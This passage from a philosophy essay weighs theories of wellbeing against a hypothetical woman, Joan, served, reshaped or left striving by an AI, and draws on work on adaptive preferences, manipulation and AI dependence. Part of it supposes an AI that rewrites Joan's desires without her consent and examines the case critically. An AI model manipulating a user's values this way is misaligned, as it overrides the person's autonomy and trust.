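The information test makes the comparison between the served and striving lives less certain. Suppose Joan learns what she would have to give up to spend years writing, and her wish to write a novel falls in strength from 8 to 3. Her wish for someone to love her freely stays at 8. The served life then scores 40 − 11 = 29 and the striving life 10 + 11 = 21. Suppose instead she learns how absorbing the work is, and her wish to write rises to 10. The served life now scores 22 and the striving life 28. Someone would have to inform her to find out which would happen, and the result may depend on how they did it.

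The test is more helpful about what the AI should have done on Tuesday. When Joan asked what was wrong with her second chapter, she didn't expect the AI to return a faultless version. If she had foreseen that she would read it and close the file, she would probably have asked only for notes. To work this out, the AI needed to know only her existing aim and what was likely to happen in the next hour, not what every possible life is like, so most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections don't apply. The served life can therefore fall short even where the AI could easily have given Joan what she wanted.

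### Grapes out of reach

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still have desires that look suspect because of how they arose. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an adaptive preference, which is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the available options. He asked why satisfying such a preference should count for much if a lack of options produced it.

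Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training one's character, as the Stoics recommended, because adaptation happens without the person intending it. He also distinguishes it from learning. Someone who has tried both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably still prefer the country if a city flat becomes available, whereas the fox would want the grapes again if the branch dropped. Elster suggests that a want can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to act on it or not.

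The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they take pleasure in small mercies and no longer want what they can't hope to get. If we measure their wellbeing by satisfied desires, we will think they are doing better than they are. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows, although widows were generally more deprived. The survey measured people's opinions of their health, not their desires, and some of the widows may not have wanted to complain.

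In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than the men earned and saw no point in objecting. Nussbaum concludes that a theory of justice can't rely on people's existing preferences, and proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. H. E. Baber replies in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that the women in such examples have chosen the best of their bad options and would take something better if offered it, so they don't prefer their situations.

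Baber's description fits served Joan, who has stopped asking for the two things no servant can provide but still wants them. Over thirty years those wants might weaken, without the AI intending it, since people often lose interest in what they never do. On Parfit's sum, her score would rise by 1 for every point of strength that either want lost. The served life could gradually become something like the reshaped one, and a system that monitored only her satisfaction would record an improvement.

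Wayne Sumner makes the origin of people's attitudes part of his theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that wellbeing consists in being happy with one's life, provided that this happiness is informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning the truth wouldn't change it, and autonomous if the person judges her life by standards that are her own, not the product of indoctrination or manipulation. Desire theorists can borrow this condition, though Sumner isn't one himself, and count a fulfilled want only if it is informed and autonomous. They can do so without holding, as many list theorists do, that autonomy is good in itself.

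### Two Joans who disagree

Reshaped Joan can pass the information test, because nobody deceives her and she may know exactly what the AI did to her. But if the AI changed her wants without her agreement, the new wants fail the autonomy test. The effect on her score depends on how we treat the wants the AI removed.

| Wants that count | Served life | Reshaped life |
|---|---|---|
| All the wants she has in that life | 24 | 60 |
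| The same, without the four the AI created | 24 | 40 |
| Her original ten wants | 24 | 24 |

Excluding the four new wants lowers the score to 40, still well above the served life, because the AI also removed two frustrated wants and a test that only excludes wants can't restore them. The score falls to 24 only if we also count those two wants, which she would still have if the AI had left her alone. Counting them only brings the reshaped life level with the served life, and the desire theorist then faces the same dilemma over hypothetical desires.

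Perhaps her old wants should count because she once really had them. Heathwood tests this idea with someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. It seems best for him not to jump, however long he wanted to, which suggests that past desires no longer count. But Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want the thing only if we still want it when the time comes. The wish to skydive is probably like this, but people's wishes about their own burial are not.

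Joan's wish to write a novel may have been unconditional. At thirty she might have hated the thought of no longer caring about it. Dale Dorsey has proposed that fulfilling a past desire benefits people at the time they had the desire. On that view, young Joan is worse off because she never writes the book, even though her later self loses nothing.

Parfit's addict always regrets the addiction, but reshaped Joan is glad of the change and might say that the unwritten novel had weighed on her. Her gladness is weak evidence that the change was good for her. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more just because they chose it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. Yet one of the several tests they propose also relies on hindsight, and reshaped Joan would easily pass it. When a person looks back on a period with the AI, her dissatisfaction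 with it must stay below a set limit.

Carroll and colleagues found that different methods of training AI favour a person's preferences from different stages of life. A system that learns from what people do tends to favour their early preferences, while one that learns from the ratings they give afterwards favours later ones. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in question.

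With the numbers used here, this rule doesn't protect Joan. The reshaped life scores far higher by her new desires and ties with the served life by her original ones, because the served life wouldn't have given her the novel or the freely given love either. The change fails the test only if the original Joan also wanted nobody to tamper with her mind. If that desire had a strength of 6, the served life would score 30 by her original standards and the reshaped life 18. Many people have such a desire, and it may be the best protection a desire theory can give them. Kanwal and Tran raise a different objection, that doing nothing always passes the test, so the rule would often recommend it.

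Whether full information would undo the AI's work depends on how the AI changed her. If it only kept novels and old notebooks out of her sight until the wish faded, Brandt's procedure might revive it. But if it changed the way her brain responds, she could read every notebook and feel nothing. Brandt would then have to call her new wants rational because no information can shift them. An AI that was better at reshaping people would produce more rational desires, which can't be right if "rational" is supposed to tell us what is good for someone.

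If we required her to learn first-hand what caring about the novel was like, she would have to care about it again for a while. There would then be two informed versions of Joan, one who cares and one who remembers caring, and we couldn't tell from the facts which one to consult.

In Thomas Nagel's more extreme example, a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all the desires he has left. Nagel thinks this is a severe misfortune for the man, even though the man doesn't mind it. He couldn't be told what he has lost unless his mind were restored first. Nobody manipulated him, so if Nagel is right, losing one's old desires can be a misfortune even when no one is to blame.

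### Education and manipulation

Every desire has causes, and many good desires began as adaptations to circumstances. An injured runner who takes up swimming and grows to love it has adapted her preferences, and she seems better off for it. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. Joan's reshaped desires pass this test, since she is happy to have them.

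Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that whether a preference is adaptive doesn't in itself matter. Two women might lose interest in writing on the same day, one because an AI edited her desires and the other through an ordinary change of heart, and live exactly alike from then on. It is hard to believe that one of these lives would be much better than the other for the woman living it. The first woman has a serious complaint about how the AI's builders treated her, but anything missing from her life is also missing from the other woman's.

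Dorsey's position seems largely right, and it removes much of the reason to make a desire's origin part of a theory of wellbeing. People who are sure that reshaped Joan and the second woman have both lost something probably think that writing a good novel is good for people whether or not they want to write one.

Even so, the people who design AI systems need some way to tell education from manipulation, because manipulating people wrongs them even if it leaves them well off. Requiring consent beforehand would rule out teaching a child to love the piano, since she can't consent to a love she doesn't yet have. Requiring approval afterwards would permit the reshaped life. A ban on hidden influence would rule out subliminal advertising but not an AI that told Joan exactly what it was doing. Requiring that the change be reversible would rule out teaching people to read, because nobody can unlearn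 that at will.

Edelman and colleagues suggest comparing the new value with the old one. A change is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in what the person valued before. It may also reconcile two conflicting values, as when someone torn between honesty and tact comes to see both as parts of respect for the person she is talking to. When the AI removed Joan's wish to write a novel because it was hard to satisfy, it didn't correct any mistake in what she valued. She would have corrected one if she had given up the novel because she realised that she had only ever wanted applause.

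This gives the right answer about Joan and is the most promising of these rules, but it depends on a view about which changes count as corrections, which the facts alone can't settle, as the grass-counter example showed. Edelman and colleagues accept that designers must take a stance on how values work, but hope to do so without deciding which values people should have. That may be possible when a person can explain what was wrong with her earlier view, but it is harder when she has simply stopped caring.

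### Limiting how far AI can change people

Kanwal and Tran propose a rule that avoids judging each change separately. A designer compares how a person's preferences would develop with the AI and how they would develop under some baseline, then limits the difference:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the AI], E[θₜ under the baseline])

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, E for their expected value, and d for a measure of distance. The difference Δ(t) must never exceed a set maximum, which prevents sudden changes. The sum of the differences over the whole period must also stay within a fixed bound, which limits lasting changes.

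Suppose we describe Joan's preferences by the strengths of her wants and measure distance by adding up the changes in those strengths. Removing two wants of strength 8 and adding four of strength 5 gives 16 + 20 = 36. If we measure the distance once a year and the change lasts thirty years, it uses 1,080 of the budget. An enthusiasm that changes her wants by the same amount but lasts one year uses 36.

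The measure does not account for whether a change is for the better, so a teacher who replaced two idle wants with four worthwhile ones could also score 36. Because it compares averages, opposite effects can cancel out. A system equally likely to make Joan more or less religious might leave her expected preferences unchanged and appear to have no influence. Designers could fix this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

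Choosing the baseline is harder. If it is a life without AI, Joan would still have her bad back, and pain affects what people want. Her desires in even the served life might then differ from the baseline by more than the limit, although the AI never tried to change her. If the baseline is a life with an AI that only grants requests, any loss of ambition caused by thirty years of service counts as normal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. But if a good tutor would have raised Joan's wish to write from 8 to 10, an AI that left it at 8 would differ from the baseline by 2, and leaving her wish alone would count as influence under the rule.

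Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for people whose existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, and that someone has to decide which changes are improvements. They also combine the limit with other requirements, such as one that the system should not increase people's factual errors. The limit seems useful as a precaution against large, fast changes that nobody has examined, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular change was good for Joan.

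In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that satisfying a preference an AI has induced is not equivalent to flourishing through an informed commitment that a person endorses on reflection and can revise. This assumes that agency is part of flourishing. Heathwood would deny that, since he counts Joan's desire for anything that genuinely attracts her as relevant to her wellbeing.

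Ruan also makes the weaker claim that the more an AI shapes people's preferences, the less we can learn from their choices about how well they are doing. People with any theory of wellbeing can accept this. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections in which people who lost access to Facebook reported greater wellbeing. They had been using it by choice, so their choices were a poor guide even to their own reports of how they felt.

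Much simpler systems than Joan's already affect people without arguing with them. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts an algorithm showed them changed the emotions they expressed, although the posts weren't meant to persuade them of anything. They also cite research in which recommender systems made people's choices more alike over time without making people more satisfied.

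Both findings suggest that a system can influence people just by selecting what they see, so a rule against manipulative arguments would miss much of this influence. But neither finding is about what people wanted from their own lives. A shift in mood across a population can be slight for each person, and people may choose the same things only because a system shows them the same things.

Developers have begun to address these questions in their instructions to their models. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to look beyond the literal request to a person's deeper aims and wellbeing, and treats reliance on it as acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. In the Model Spec it reorganised in October 2026, OpenAI asks its models to serve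 what people value, within limits set by the company, and treats people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. Under either approach, the AI would probably have sent Joan notes on her chapter, since she had asked what was wrong with it. Both standards help less with reshaped Joan, who would sincerely endorse her reliance on the AI and whose instructions would accurately express what she now values.

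## Objective lists and the goods AI can or cannot supply

Reshaped Joan endorses the way she lives, but a list theorist can still hold that the AI made her worse off by reducing her autonomy. To defend that view, the theorist has to decide which goods belong on the list, how much each is worth, and how much of each Joan has. How much she has depends partly on whether an AI can give people such goods at all.

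### What goes on the list

Parfit offered his list only as an illustration. Besides the goods mentioned earlier, it includes moral goodness, having children and the awareness of true beauty. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker (2015) argues for five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. The table of Joan's five lives has a column for each of these five goods.

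Hooker leaves beauty off his list because it would add nothing new. If beauty is a matter of taste, like the deliciousness of pears, then finding things beautiful benefits people through pleasure or shared enjoyment. If it is objective, then perceiving it is a kind of important knowledge. He leaves out moral goodness more tentatively. People feel sorry for someone who has no friends, but not for someone merely because he fails to live a morally good life. Hooker admits that they may withhold sympathy for other reasons, such as thinking the person deserves to do badly.

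His main test is to imagine two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the good in question. If that life seems better for the person living it, he checks whether something else could explain the difference. For example, a life with more achievement might seem better only because success is enjoyable. He replies that people often give up pleasure and friends to achieve things, and that someone can achieve something important without ever finding out.

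Perfectionists think everything on the list is good for the same reason: it develops and exercises characteristic human capacities. Knowledge exercises reason, for instance, and friendship fits our nature as social animals. If they are right, this suggests that an AI can't simply give people the goods that depend on using their own capacities, because nobody can exercise another person's capacities for them.

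Perfectionism has trouble explaining why pleasure is good, since a warm bath exercises few human capacities. Perfectionists may also be choosing capacities to suit a list of goods they already believe in, since they leave out the characteristic human capacity for holding grudges. The theory faces another problem if human nature becomes fully malleable, as Bostrom expects. If an AI engineered people with no capacity for sustained effort, a perfectionist could judge their lives by the old human nature, which they no longer have, or by the new one, and find nothing missing. Desire theorists faced much the same choice over the wants that the AI removed from Joan.

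List theorists don't have to accept perfectionism. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, points out that traditional versions of perfectionism make stronger claims than a list does, because they usually propose a single ideal of human life and base it on something only humans have. A list leaves room for people to flourish in different ways.

### Adding up the five lives

The simplest way to score a life is to put pleasure on the same scale as the other goods and add them all up:

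wellbeing = pleasure ÷ 10 + knowledge + friendship + achievement + autonomy

The second and third columns of the table below multiply pleasure by 5 and by 10. The last column takes the square root of each score before adding, which is one of many ways to represent Hooker's assumption that each good benefits people less the more of it they already have.

| Life | Equal weights | Pleasure × 5 | Pleasure × 10 | Diminishing returns |
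|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 2.1 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Deceived | 1.5 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Reshaped | 1.7 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Striving | 3.6 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Bliss | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the striving life comes first by a wide margin and the bliss life comes last. The reshaped life scores 0.4 below the served life, and the whole difference is in autonomy. The two lives tied under hedonism, and the reshaped life was far ahead under Parfit's sum of desires.

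The ranking depends on how much pleasure counts. The bliss life ranks above the served life once pleasure counts about 4.7 times as much as each other good, and above the striving life at 6.2. The served life ranks above the striving life only at 8.5, when the bliss life already ranks above both. So with these figures, no weight on pleasure puts the served life first. Someone who thinks Joan's comfort makes up for everything she doesn't do ought to think bliss would make up for it better.

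The ranking depends on the ceiling on pleasure as much as on its weight. If the bliss life's pleasure score should be 100 instead of 10, a possibility considered in the section on hedonism, its overall score is 10 even with equal weights, far above the striving life's. Diminishing returns would bring that overall score down to 3.2, just above the served life's and well below the striving life's. Hooker also suggests that passive pleasures may belong to a lower order, so that no amount of them is worth a significant amount of the other goods. Nobody has a method for finding the right weights, and a list theorist who ranks the striving life first is judging that pleasure is worth less than about six times as much as friendship.

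Parfit also counts being deceived as bad in itself. If years of it subtract 0.5, the deceived life falls to 1.0, level with bliss.

### Answers and understanding

An AI can give Joan more answers than any library, but Hooker, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, holds that knowledge is worth more when it explains a great deal. On this view, knowing the basic truths of physics is worth more than knowing the batting averages of middling baseball players in one month thirty-three years ago.

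When Joan asked why the sky sometimes turns green before hail, she got an excellent explanation. Understanding it would have let her work out whether the same cloud would look green at noon, whereas if she had merely remembered the answer, she would have had to ask again. By evening she had forgotten most of the explanation and was left with little understanding or knowledge of the subject.

The served life gets only 0.4 for knowledge because Joan asks for answers and stops there, not because of a limit on what AI can do. A patient AI tutor could have asked her about the noon sky, waited while she got it wrong, and helped her see why. Joan has to do some of the thinking herself to understand, but an AI can make that much easier.

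Bostrom imagines machines that could install the understanding directly in Joan's brain. Hooker would probably count this as a benefit, since he thinks a person gains even from important wisdom that she stumbles on. Some philosophers, including John Greco and Ernest Sosa, treat knowledge as a kind of achievement, in which someone reaches the truth through her own ability. On their view, it is less clear that Joan would know what the machine had installed.

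Hooker thinks that knowing important facts about oneself, such as one's own failings, is worth more than knowing general truths about physics. On Tuesday, the AI served Joan worst in this respect. When she asked what was wrong with her second chapter, it gave her a faultless version, from which she learned nothing about her weaknesses as a writer.

### Friends and companions

Friends care about each other for the other's sake. For Joan's dinner companion to be her friend, it would have to care about her, and she would have to be able to benefit it. Nobody knows whether an AI system can have wellbeing. If the companion has none, Joan can be fond of it but can't do it any good. A companion that does have wellbeing but can't leave is closer to a captive than a friend.

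Psychologists have tested the separate question of whether chatbots relieve loneliness. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive bot, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9 per cent among those who texted a person and around 2 per cent in each of the other groups.

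Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that AI companions don't offer people the chance to give something back. That fits the idea that friendship requires mutual care, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group had a bot that needed their help. It could also matter that Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and that the students might meet a fellow student on campus. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), chatting daily with an AI companion likewise had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games.

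Joan's AI mostly helps her with practical tasks, and a larger experiment studied people who mostly use AI this way. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. The people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some described asking friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI.

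These effects are small, and the participants knew which group they were in. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or broader psychological wellbeing. A hedonist would therefore see little to worry about. A list theorist has more reason for concern, because people form and keep friendships by seeing each other, and an AI that answers every question removes some occasions to do so.

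Someone could stop feeling lonely without having a friend, so a list theorist wouldn't count an AI companion as a friend just because it cured loneliness completely. Counting it as one might raise served Joan's friendship score from 0.4 to 0.8, which would bring her to 2.5 overall, still far below the striving life's total. The AI can certainly help with human friendships, as it did when it found Ada, who wrote back.

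### Choosing for oneself

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives three conditions for autonomy. A person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to keep him alive. The man can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no choice that matters.

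One could argue that Joan deserves more than 0.5, because she has far more options than almost anyone in history and nobody manipulates her in the served life. The lower score can be defended because nearly all her options are things to ask for, while Raz wanted people to have options that call on a variety of abilities. Thirty years of leaving the planning to an AI may also have weakened her ability to plan. Raising her score to 0.8 would add only 0.3 to her total.

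The reshaped life scores 0.1 because it fails the independence condition. But Dorsey argues that the origin of a want doesn't in itself matter, which casts doubt on that penalty. Without the penalty, the reshaped life scores 2.1, the same as the served life. A list theorist can still lower its score if the AI keeps steering what Joan wants, since she then never gets to choose for herself.

Current AI assistants can displace people's judgement without changing what they want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that users would come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions and write messages that should have expressed their own values.

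Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users asked for romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for the next one. Users in the most dependent group asked such things as whether to shower or eat first.

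Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, partly because the classifiers often identified such cases by the users' expressions of regret. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

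People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that asked them to answer the question themselves. Even so, the ratings suggest that people often like having their judgement replaced, at least at the time. Joan's satisfaction with her AI is therefore poor evidence that she is living autonomously.

People can rely on AI in some ways without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation. She can still go where she chooses. Joan also keeps her autonomy when she lets the AI pick a restaurant, if she doesn't much mind where she eats.

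### Why a granted result isn't an achievement

Writing a good novel and baking a perfect soufflé would both be achievements. Bradford (2016), summarizing her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that all achievements involve a difficult process that competently brings about a product. The product need not be valuable. The first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though standing on the summit is worth nothing in itself. Getting there by helicopter would have been too easy to be one.

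Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Achievement also requires competence, because someone might struggle towards a goal with no real idea of what she is doing. But an achiever may still need luck, as in Bradford's example of the development of penicillin.

Bradford adds to perfectionism to explain why difficulty can make something good, even though people usually try to avoid it. She argues that the will is a characteristic human capacity that earlier perfectionists overlooked, and that difficult activities exercise it a great deal. Competence also exercises reason.

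The faultless second chapter fails Bradford's test because Joan, like the passenger in the helicopter, did nothing difficult. She asked a question, and the AI did the writing. It does not matter that the chapter is good or that it would not exist if she had not asked.

Effort may not be essential to every achievement. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford's theory focuses too narrowly on the will, and proposes that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. This would explain how an opera that came easily to Mozart could still be a great achievement. The proposal doesn't give Joan an achievement, though, because asking for a chapter exercises hardly any of her capacities.

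Comparing a life of doing things with a life of receiving them is hard because the two feel different (see the section on the experience machine). A thought experiment can remove that difference. Two Joans each finish a manuscript and die the next day, unsure whether it is any good. The same admired novel appears in both cases. The first Joan wrote every word of it, while the second wrote a poor draft that an AI turned into the same book after her death. Their lives felt the same, neither died with a false belief about the book's quality, and the world got the same novel. If the first Joan had the better life, the most likely reason is that she succeeded in writing a good book.

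A desire theorist can instead explain this by saying that both women wanted to write a good book and only one did. To rule this out, we can suppose that both only wanted a good book to exist and didn't care who wrote it. The first life may still seem somewhat better, but the difference is less obvious. This suggests that achievement has some value of its own, but that part of its appeal comes from people wanting it.

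### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation will make achievement harder to find at work. They begin with Lee Sedol, who won eighteen world titles at the board game Go. He lost a match 4–1 to the AI program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later because he could no longer be the best.

One account of achievement draws on Bradford's but treats achievement as a matter of degree. An achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person contributed more to it through something other than luck, if she put in more time and effort, and if she acted voluntarily. Someone who wins the lottery helped cause her own wealth by buying a ticket, but her contribution relied too heavily on luck to count for much.

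Automation can reduce the first three. When a machine takes over a job completely, the worker no longer contributes to the result. When people work alongside machines, they may end up maintaining them, like a road crew who set up the stage for a musician, or following their instructions, as warehouse workers do when an algorithm plans their route. In both cases the person's work is useful, but it is usually less valuable or less demanding than the work the machine now does. This leaves a gap between people and the outcomes they used to bring about.

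Supervising a machine can preserve more of the achievement. If Joan had spent five years directing the AI through two hundred drafts, rejecting most of them for good reasons, she would have achieved something, much as a film director does, though not the same thing as writing the novel. But Danaher and Nyholm warn that supervisors can't always take credit for the results. AlphaGo's programmers built a system that found its own moves, some of which surprised them.

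In reply, *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates a weak version of the argument, that automation takes away some opportunities for achievement, from a strong version, that it leaves people with fewer opportunities overall. The weak version is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply the strong one. An AI that handles Joan's tax return and repairs her back removes no achievement she would miss, and it gives her time and health to write. The strong version would follow only if AI took over difficult tasks faster than people found new ones worth doing.

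### When nobody needs to do anything

It seems this would happen in Bostrom's post-instrumental world, but he is fairly optimistic. In *Deep Utopia* he describes five kinds of value that would remain: pleasure, rich experience, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and purposes that depend on other people.

AI may supply enormous amounts of pleasure and rich experience, but these don't replace achievement. On the additive score, raising served Joan's pleasure from 7 to 10 adds 0.3, while striving Joan's lead in achievement is 0.6. Pleasure would have to count twice as much to make up the difference. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never defends a way of weighing these goods against each other, and without one nobody can tell whether the added pleasure and experience make up for the lost achievement.

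Activity for its own sake comes closer. Joan could play the piano every evening with no thought of performing. This would exercise her abilities, and gradually mastering a hard sonata would also be an achievement. An artificial purpose is a goal she sets herself that she can reach only by her own efforts, such as learning the sonata without any device that moves her fingers.

Other people can also give Joan reasons to make an effort. Her friend Ada might want a letter that Joan wrote herself, even though the AI could write a better one. This seems to be the best answer to the achievement gap, because Joan doesn't have to invent the difficulty. As long as people care who does something for them, an AI can't make everyone's efforts redundant. But these efforts can fill only so much of a life. Ada probably doesn't need Joan to clean the river by hand, for example.

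### Games with help one request away

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games would be enough for a good life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid carrying it there, the easiest method, because those rules make golf possible. Suits imagined a Utopia in which people could have whatever they needed without working for it, and argued that they would spend their lives playing games. Building a house by hand would be a game there, because anyone could have a house by wishing for one.

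He also foresaw that some of his Utopians might decide a life of mere games wasn't worth living and persuade themselves that their houses were really needed.

Whether games give people real achievements depends on what their unnecessary obstacles add. Danaher and Nyholm say that people don't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Bradford, by contrast, accepts that washing clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, though not one that many people have much reason to pursue. She notes that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. These hobbies suggest that people value some difficulty for its own sake.

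The two positions are closer than they look. Typing her novel with one finger would make Joan's work harder, but it wouldn't take any more skill as a writer. If she wrote it without the AI, she would have to judge for herself whether a scene worked, and learning to do that is most of what makes writing a good novel an achievement. A restriction seems to add to an achievement when it requires someone to use a worthwhile ability more.

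Joan's success isn't any less real just because help was available. A mountaineer who could have called a helicopter but didn't has still climbed the mountain. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Help that is always available can even make a task harder, because Joan has to resist it every time she gets stuck. On Bradford's account, resisting it exercises her will further.

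She may not resist asking the AI to write part of the book, though. If it always grants her latest request, it will write chapter nine for her on the worst evening of the third year, and then she won't have written the whole book herself. She could guard against this by asking it in advance to refuse such requests until she finishes. To respect that wish, the AI would sometimes have to refuse what she was asking for at the time.

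Games can't replace every kind of achievement. How great an achievement is depends partly on the value of its result, and a woman who discovers a cure that a machine could have produced that afternoon hasn't saved anyone. In a world where AI can do everything, people could still achieve difficult things, but they could less often do things that others badly needed from them, and doing such things may be most of what achievement means for a nurse or an engineer.

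Joan wants to write a novel, so she would lose less. If she spent her mornings writing it and let the AI do everything else, her achievement score might rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and her autonomy score from 0.5 to 0.7. Her total would then be 2.7 with the same AI. This would not quite be the served life, since she would be doing something substantial unaided, but it shows that her low achievement score comes largely from how she uses the AI.

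### Is the list arbitrary?

Critics of list theories ask why some goods are on the list and others are not. Hooker excludes beauty and moral goodness, which Parfit included, and Fletcher includes virtue and self-respect. If nothing connects the items, each theorist may just be listing what they happen to admire.

Fletcher's answer is that all explanations stop somewhere. Hedonists can't easily say why pleasure is good, and nobody thinks their list of one item is arbitrary. Reichlin thinks list theorists can do better. What the goods have in common, he argues, is that they are desirable, and something is desirable if it passes five tests:

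1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing can come to see that it benefits them.
5. People miss it badly when they lose it.

Revenge fails because its satisfaction soon fades. Six goods pass: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, and health. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, since it seldom satisfies people for long. Leaving it out would lower the served life's score to 1.4, the striving life's to 3.1, and the bliss life's to zero.

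These tests are useful, but they don't remove all the arbitrariness. Reichlin says that the five tests are jointly sufficient, yet money seems to do rather well on them, since people want it, welcome it, and miss it badly when they lose it. The tests don't establish that money is good only for what it buys, so the theorist has to know that already. Having a tireless servant might pass as well. Reichlin also treats stamp collecting as an achievement but excludes counting blades of grass, because the goal must have "a recognizable place in human life", which depends on customs that change.

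The disagreement matters less than it seems for comparing Joan's lives. As Reichlin points out, friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on nearly every list, and the striving life has more of all three than the served life. Adding aesthetic experience or health would change the ranking only if the served life had far more of it. The weight given to pleasure matters much more, and the five tests don't supply one.

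### Goods that leave people cold

The other main objection is that nothing can be good for a person who is completely indifferent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the resonance constraint, and it draws many people to desire theories. The contented carpenter with no interest in organic chemistry shows why people find it plausible.

Reichlin replies that people rarely stay indifferent to the goods on his list for long. Shy people who don't want friends often find that friendship makes their lives better once someone has persuaded them to try it. He takes their later enjoyment as evidence that friendship was good for them all along, not as what makes it good. He accepts that a few people may never come to value these goods, and that autonomy may be worth less to someone who finds decisions distressing.

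Hooker takes a firmer view. He imagines a woman who spends years resenting a relationship she didn't choose, then realises it was one of the most significant things in her life. She may conclude that she had been better off than she knew. If that conclusion is true, he argues, it would have been just as true had she died before reaching it. Her resentment was bad for her, but it didn't cancel the good of the relationship.

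The example is persuasive partly because she does come to see the relationship's value. Hooker is also committed to saying that the relationship could have benefited someone who would have resented it no matter how long she lived or how well she understood it, which is harder to accept.

An AI that can change people's wants makes such cases easier to produce. Reichlin's reply relies on the prediction that people will value the goods on the list once they have experienced them. Suppose the AI has changed Joan so thoroughly that she could write a superb novel and feel nothing about it. The prediction fails for her, although it remains true of most people. A list theorist can insist that the novel would still be good for her, but she could reasonably ask why other people's reactions should be evidence about her own good. Some philosophers who take her question seriously keep the list but add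 the condition that the person must also enjoy or want what is on it.

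## Hybrid theories and enjoyment of worthless things

At the end of the appendix in which he sorted the theories, Parfit suggests, without arguing for it, that things on the list may benefit only people who care for them. He observes that some hedonists think knowledge or the awareness of beauty wouldn't be good for someone who took no pleasure in it and had no wish for it to continue. They conclude that all the value lies in the liking. But this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge a person doesn't care for and pleasure she takes in something pointless might each be worth nothing to her, while knowledge she delights in is worth a great deal. If so, hedonists and list theorists have each "put forward as sufficient something that was only necessary".

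### One good with two conditions

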